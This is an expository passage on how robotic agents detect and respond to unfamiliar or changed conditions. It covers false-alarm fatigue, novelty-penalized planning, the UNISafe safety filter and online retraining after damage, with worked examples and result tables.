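*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, so most alarms are false. Operators may then respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Studies cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* found that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Hospital staff sometimes silence or disable them. In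 a 2016 case described in *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*, the crew of a Scottish trawler had switched off a flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them, and three of them drowned when the boat flooded.

The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites driving-simulator studies in which warnings made people brake sooner even with false-alarm rates above 20%. In the paper's own first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips and indicated which side a hazard was on. They responded an average of 289 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep sounded at that moment, and 77 milliseconds after it began when the beep came half a second earlier. The early beep reduced accuracy by about 3% compared with no beep. Every clip contained a hazard, so no warning was false.

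Earlier warnings can also cause more false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a threat may disappear after an early alert. A robot's supervisor faces the same trade-off, but none of these studies establishes how many false alarms would make the supervisor stop responding.

### Steering away from the unfamiliar

An agent can also calculate novelty scores for its plans and reject those that lead somewhere unfamiliar. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added this to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts compressed image features. The original planner tries many action sequences and prefers those whose predicted final state is closest to a goal image. Jing and Boularias trained a variational autoencoder on the world model's training images, and added its reconstruction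 error for every predicted state to the cost of a plan:

cost = distance to goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors).

Suppose one plan is predicted to end 0.20 from the goal with a total reconstruction error of 0.8, and another 0.30 away with an error of 0.2. The planner picks the first plan when w = 0. When w = 0.25, the costs are 0.40 and 0.35, so it picks the second, more familiar plan.

The team tested the method on three simulated tasks (pushing a pile of particles, pushing a rope and moving a cloth) and deliberately kept the training sets small. They measured the results by the *Chamfer distance*, which is how far the points of the final arrangement are from the nearest points of the intended one, and averaged it over five scenes. The table gives the change in this distance compared with the original planner, so a negative figure is an improvement.

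| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The main results use the best weight for each task, which a team wouldn't know in advance. With a weight of 0.25 throughout, the rope improvement would have been 18% instead of 27%. The cloth results rise and fall as the weight increases, which suggests that five scenes are too few to measure the effect precisely. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty also discourages unseen states that might be useful.

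A more serious weakness is that the autoencoder scores only the predicted state, which can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong. A test by Seo and colleagues suggests this matters. They trained a world model on 1,000 safe trips by a simulated car, then measured how well several safety monitors classified starting positions as safe or unsafe. A monitor based on the density of predicted states alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Including the action in the density raised this to 0.92, and the team's own measure of ensemble disagreement reached 0.94.

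Their system, UNISafe, is a *safety filter*. It checks each action that a policy or a human operator proposes, and replaces it if it could lead to a failure that the robot can't avoid afterwards. UNISafe first gives every predicted state a safety margin:

m = min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}.

Here ℓ is negative if a classifier recognises a known kind of failure, u is the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction, ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or too unfamiliar. The team sets ε by conformal calibration on whole trajectories held out from training.

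The filter also has to look ahead. A delivery robot speeding towards ice is still on dry pavement, but it may already be unable to stop in time. UNISafe therefore learns a value V, which is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the rule is

V(now) = min{m(now), the highest V that any action can reach next}.

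If the present margin is 0.6 but the best available action leads to a state with V = −0.2, the present state's V is also −0.2, and the robot can no longer avoid trouble. To keep the robot out of such states, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V in the predicted state is at or below a small positive limit, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

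| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed in one attempt in five. Compared with the filter for known failures, it reduced failures by 10 percentage points, but unfinished attempts rose by 7 points and successes by only 4. The version in the last row, which doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

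The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

UNISafe can keep a robot from driving onto ice, for example, but it doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate. It also assumes that the robot starts somewhere safe and familiar and that no unknown disturbance, such as the pavement freezing under it, occurs during the task.

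### Retraining during operation

If the change is permanent, such as a damaged leg, the agent may need to learn a new way to act. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, tested this with DreamerV3, a method that trains a policy mostly on runs simulated by a learned world model. After normal training, the system does the following:

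1. Predict the next 15 states and rewards, then compare them with what happens.
2. Average the errors in the state variables, and average the reward errors separately.
3. If either average is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, resume training both the world model and the policy, using only data collected after the change.
4. Stop when the errors, the reward and the internal training measures have all levelled off.

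The method assumes that a large error in the world model means the policy is also unsure, because both learned from the same data. This is plausible but doesn't always hold. In tests by Haider and colleagues, a policy kept CartPole upright through disturbances that were easy to detect. In Domberg and Schildbach's first experiment, a simulated walking figure could sometimes carry on almost unaffected after they weakened a random joint.

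When the damage did matter, the walker usually recovered within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, although it still tripped occasionally. In the next test, three motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot were slowed to a third of their normal speed. Over nine runs, the robot's gait became stable after an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In another run, the measures never settled and the system stopped the attempt.

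The third test moved a model car from simulation to a real track. The car drove jerkily and crashed at first, and took about eight minutes to become stable. It needed roughly 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes at 20 steps per second, to earn about as much reward as in simulation.

The team then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% because the car sometimes spun out of control on corners, but the average state error barely changed. The error in predicting the car's rate of turn had risen sharply, but averaging it with the errors for the other variables hid most of the increase. A fault that develops slowly could also escape detection because the recent mean would rise along with the errors.

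Retraining on a false alarm wastes time and could weaken skills that the robot still needs, because the system discards earlier experience as possibly out of date. Even when retraining succeeds, the world model learns to treat a damaged leg as normal, so the monitor may stop reporting a fault that a mechanic should repair.

Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that the agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. This is acceptable for a model car in a laboratory, but not for a delivery robot that could slide into a road. Saving the recordings and retraining in a simulator would be safer, if the simulator can reproduce the change.

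### Choosing a response

| Response | Time needed | Cost of a false alarm | When the robot can't safely stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast | 46 seconds in the 2024 tests | Computation and delay | Needs another system to keep the robot safe meanwhile |
| Handover | Depends on whether the person is already watching | An interruption, and perhaps slower responses later | Risky if the person has to work out what is happening |
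| Avoidance | A check before each action | Detours and unfinished tasks | Suitable while a safe, familiar action remains |
| Retraining | Minutes in the 2026 tests | Needless practice and possible loss of skill | Suitable only if mistakes are tolerable |

The share of alarms that are real also affects the choice of response. With the surgical monitor's error rates and one failure in 100 runs, about 72 of every 100 alarms would be false. A response is then worthwhile only if its average benefit in a real emergency is more than about 2.6 times (72/28) the loss it causes after a false alarm. Slowing down for ten seconds would easily meet that standard if it sometimes prevented a crash, but calling a supervisor away from other work might not.

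A team can combine the responses so that false alarms cause less disruption. A delivery robot could slow down or move to the nearest safe place as soon as the alarm sounds, then make a new forecast and call a person only if that forecast is poor.

How far an agent should adapt also depends on whether help is available. In Domberg and Schildbach's example, a factory inspection robot with a faulty joint may need to adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover stuck on another planet can't wait for one, so it may have to keep trying new movements even if they cause further damage.
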